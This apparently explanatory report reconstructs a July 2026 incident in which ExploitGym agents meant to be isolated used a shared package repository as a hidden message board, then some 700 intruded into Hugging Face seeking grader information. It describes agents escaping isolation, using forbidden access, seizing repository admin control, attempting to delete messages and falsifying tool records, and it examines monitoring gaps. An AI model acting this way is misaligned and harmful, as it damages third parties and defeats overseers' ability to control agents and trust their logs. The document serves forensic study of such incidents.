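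*Attestation* can provide evidence of which program wrote a log. A protected part of the machine signs a statement that identifies the running program, so a monitor can check that nobody has replaced it with a modified version. This requires special hardware and trust in whoever certifies that hardware. Attestation also can't correct faults in the approved program. It could have confirmed that an unmodified copy of SWE-agent wrote the 19 incomplete logs, but the rejected replies would still have been missing.

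## How much of the July 2026 OpenAI agent incident could be reconstructed?

After an incident in July 2026, investigators had to use many of these methods together, on records not designed for the purpose. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit security flaws in software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but some found they could leave messages in Artifactory, the shared repository from which they installed software packages. About 1,200 agents used the repository as a message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for information about the program that scored the test.

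### Who knew what, and when

Weeks before the intrusion, people at OpenAI had seen agents exchanging messages through the repository. The table is based on the technical report OpenAI published in August 2026.

| Date | Who | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team at OpenAI | An agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call responders | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to ExploitGym agents using the repository as a message board |
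| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Signs that someone had gained administrator control of the repository |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An intrusion, which it disclosed that day and attributed to an unknown AI agent |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security staff | Unusual activity by accounts linked to the repository, which they traced to ExploitGym |
| 20 July | Both companies | Evidence that they were investigating the same incident |

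Hugging Face suspected an AI agent but learned only in the following week that OpenAI was responsible, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). On 17 July, OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, had already asked whether the intrusion had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a conference talk by OpenAI, lists this under 16 July. By then OpenAI held transcripts of the agents responsible and Hugging Face held logs of what the agents had done, but neither company knew that the two sets of records described the same incident.

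Matching records connected the OpenAI incident to an intrusion at Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. Its investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's repository and the same outside account. Any one of these matches might have had another explanation, but together they left little doubt that the incidents were connected.

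### Missing records and missing communication

The delay in recognising the incident had more to do with how people used the information they had than with gaps in the records.

The clearest example is the message board. The responders of 27 June knew about it, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. When OpenAI repaired the repository on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the board or how much the agents' communication mattered. Chandy and Misra's results imply that they could learn of it only through a chain of messages from someone who knew. OpenAI doesn't explain where that chain broke. Its cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new message board by the next day. The leaders didn't have the chance to consider the full information, though they might have made the same decision with it.

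One possible reason is that the early signs didn't clearly belong to any one team. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue and only later as a case of models pursuing their tasks in unacceptable ways. Someone who saw only a security problem would have looked for a flaw to fix, so a message board that agents could use without exploiting any flaw may have seemed unimportant.

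OpenAI also had records that nobody read in time. It kept the agents' *chains of thought*, the text a model writes while reasoning, in which they openly discussed the board. The company says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is its own estimate, made with hindsight, but it implies the evidence was already in the transcripts.

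The data also had gaps, including missing times and lost parts of transcripts. These mainly affected the investigators who later tried to reconstruct what the agents had done.

### The records behind the independent investigation

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine its records. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

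The investigators' first source was a copy of the part of the repository that served as the main message board. It contained about 20 million files and directories, of which about 1.2 million had names beginning with "zz". Agents used this prefix to make their messages appear first, because their usual tool listed names in reverse alphabetical order. Most of these entries were fragments of files that agents had split up to share. The investigators identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages, and estimated that the unclassified entries held a few thousand more. Counting each entry as a message would therefore overstate the number of messages by a factor of about 17.

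The search for "zz" would miss any message without the prefix, so the investigators and an OpenAI researcher examined the other 18.8 million entries. They found nothing that looked like deliberate communication.

Their second source was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning. On their first visit they received about 280, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit they found that this selection covered only a minority of the relevant activity, about 30% by OpenAI's estimate. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's location, which added about 1,000 new ones.

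From the first selection of transcripts, they had thought the word "PHASEONE", which appeared in many messages, referred to a stage of some large project. The larger set showed that it was part of the names of two agents, one that started the board and another that coordinated hundreds of agents. An investigator with only the first selection could have written a coherent account of the incident that was wrong about how it was organised.

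### Tracing messages to their writers

To estimate how much was still missing, the investigators randomly sampled 100 messages from the board, excluding shared files. For each one, an AI agent searched the transcripts for the action that created it.

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the writer and the action | 93 |
| Found the writer but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of that activity. The first figure is higher because an agent can be in the dataset even if part of its transcript is missing.

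Both are reasonable readings of the test, though a sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval is about 95% to almost 100% for the share of messages with a known writer, and about 86% to 97% for the share with a known action. The results also depend on the AI agent having matched the messages correctly.

The test measures the dataset's coverage of messages, not of agents. If agents outside the dataset sent 1% of the 63,000 messages, those 630 messages could have come from one busy agent or from several hundred agents that sent one or two each. The total of 1,200 agents is therefore less certain than the coverage of messages suggests. The test also misses agents that read the board but never wrote to it.

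Investigators had to trace messages because agents chose their own names on the board, and some impersonated others. Agents began signing messages cryptographically only on 13 July, and about 430 messages have valid signatures. With the fuller set of transcripts, the investigators could trace almost any message, and they found that a name usually belonged to one agent.

The investigators also traced chains of influence by matching messages with the agents that wrote and read them. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that came, directly or through others, from the main coordinating agent. This suggests that the coordinator reached about 30% of the agents, but the sample is small and the true share could be anywhere from 15% to 49%. Such a chain shows that the coordinator could have influenced an agent's work, and the agent's reasoning sometimes shows that it did.

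### Estimating when each action took place

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them within the available time and computing power, so the investigators had to estimate them.

They looked for places in the transcript where an agent had seen the real time, such as the output of a command that prints the date. They assumed that the entries between two such places each took equally long. If an agent saw 12:00 and then 12:10, with nine entries between them, they would date the third entry 12:03. This assumption can fail badly with language-model agents, because one entry may be a quick command and the next a long test.

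The investigators checked the method by hiding known times and estimating them from the other known times. In about 139,000 tests, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, 90% were within about a minute, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. OpenAI also supplied exact times for ten estimated actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

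These results make the method look somewhat better than it is. Known times tend to cluster, so the tests mostly covered stretches where estimating is easy. The investigators warn that some estimates may be hours off where known times are sparse, or near the start or end of a transcript. Their analysis placed one apparent case of falsification before the message board existed. They believe this was a mistake, perhaps because the estimated time was far off.

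OpenAI's technical report offers another check, since Wijk and colleagues had not seen it when they wrote theirs.

| Event (UTC) | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| An agent shares leaked Hugging Face credentials | About 09:40, 10 July | 09:41 |
| Hugging Face's servers first disclose internal data | About 04:40, 11 July | 04:38 |
| Agents first run a command on those servers | About 16:00, 11 July | 16:07 |

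The times in the two accounts agree closely, but both rely on OpenAI's records, so an error there could appear in both. Other details differ. Wijk and colleagues mention two working credentials in the first of these events, while OpenAI counts 14.

The accounts also seem to disagree about when the new board began. OpenAI dates the first write to 16:01 on 8 July, and Wijk and colleagues date the board's founding to about 23:00. Both times may be right, because Wijk and colleagues also report that the agent that started the board learned how to create entries about seven hours before it posted a message. OpenAI's time may refer to a test entry.

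Estimated times are accurate enough to show how activity rose and fell from hour to hour, but not which of two agents acted first if the actions were a minute apart and no message connects them. If each estimate may be off by five minutes, the interval rule can order two actions only when their estimated times are more than ten minutes apart.

### What the transcripts and the board left out

*Container resets* caused some of the gaps. A reset returned an agent and its sandbox to an earlier state and erased the transcript of everything the agent had done since. Messages it had sent during that time stayed on the board, so the surviving record can include a message but not the act of sending it, as in an inconsistent cut. The investigators estimate that resets erased 3–4% of the agents' activity after the agents found the board. An unknown share of the transcripts also seem to end too early.

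Agents also communicated outside the main board, including in other parts of the repository, on an outside file-storage service and in datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through the repository. Wijk and colleagues found this plausible but didn't check it carefully. They searched the transcripts and believe that only a small minority of messages went through services outside the repository. The searches could find only channels used by agents in the dataset, so they can't rule out others.

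Agents may also have changed the records. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had administrator access to the system that stored it and could have deleted or edited messages. The investigators found attempts to do this between 7 and 13 July, but none that succeeded. They had no transcripts from the agents that gained control of the system on 19 July.

About 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified tool records. All the falsified records that the investigators found were obvious, small-scale tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs, but neither account explains the difference.

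### Using AI agents to analyse the records

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the three investigators couldn't read them in six days. They relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read selected passages and checked what they could.

The investigators caught several mistakes by the agents. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which could make its behaviour seem more innocent than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the two models involved in the incident. The investigators found no sign that it had lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed.

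Several of the best-known figures depend on this analysis. The estimate that about 700 agents took part in the intrusion comes from a search in which GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript and marked relevant actions. A similar search for agents that considered warning a human about what was happening returned ten cases. Only three to six were genuine, and none of those agents warned anyone. Errors on that scale would matter less in the search for participants, because taking part in the intrusion usually left many traces in a transcript, while considering a warning might take up a single sentence.

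### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face, the target of the intrusion, made its own reconstruction. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's account of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. Hugging Face recovered the actions from logs in an outside sandbox that the agents had used, and compared them with the logs of its own systems. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed.

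Hugging Face also used AI to analyse its records, but it used a different model, GLM-5.2, so mistakes peculiar to one model are unlikely to appear in both reconstructions.

One reconstruction counts 17,600 actions and the other counts 63,000 messages. These totals can't be checked directly against each other, because an agent could send many messages without touching Hugging Face's systems, or carry out many actions without posting on the board. But the timing of the actions and messages can be compared. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of the actions took place on 11 July, more than on any other day. Traffic on the message board peaked on the same day.

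Hugging Face's account is better evidence of what happened to its systems, but it reveals less about the group behind the intrusion. The passage Schneier quotes refers to a single "agent", while OpenAI's transcripts indicate about 700. The accounts probably differ because many agents used the same outside sandbox and credentials, so their actions would have looked alike to Hugging Face.

OpenAI's transcripts show what an agent asked for and what came back, but not everything that happened on Hugging Face's servers. Wijk and colleagues took some technical details of the intrusion from the two companies' timelines, so their report doesn't confirm Hugging Face's total. Comparing the 17,600 actions with the transcripts one by one would show how many each company had missed.

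### How certain the main claims are

| Claim | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that were meant to be isolated exchanged tens of thousands of messages | Well supported | The messages survive, and investigators traced 99 of 100 to their writers |
| Hundreds of agents took part in the intrusion, most of them on 11 July | Well supported | Transcripts, messages and Hugging Face's logs fit together |
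| About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the intrusion | Estimate | The figures depend on searches by AI agents and on which transcripts OpenAI supplied |
| About 60% of the board's traffic concerned the intrusion on the afternoon of 11 July | Estimate | An AI model classified the messages |
| The main board held nearly all the agents' communication | Estimate | Nobody has a complete list of the other channels |
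| No agent deleted messages or falsified records without leaving a trace | Not settled | Successful tampering of this kind might be invisible in the surviving records |
| A large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July because something outside the group ended them | Not settled | The transcripts end at the same time but don't show why |

In the last case, the most important coordinators of the intrusion all stopped too. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed the agents, because none of them had mentioned a shared deadline. A transcript that breaks off looks much the same whether someone ended the run, the machine failed or the final part was lost.

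OpenAI may still be able to settle this from the records of whatever system started and stopped the agents. It might be able to give more exact times, since it supplied exact ones for a few actions. But more work on the existing records can't recover data that resets erased if no other copy exists, or messages sent through a channel nobody logged.
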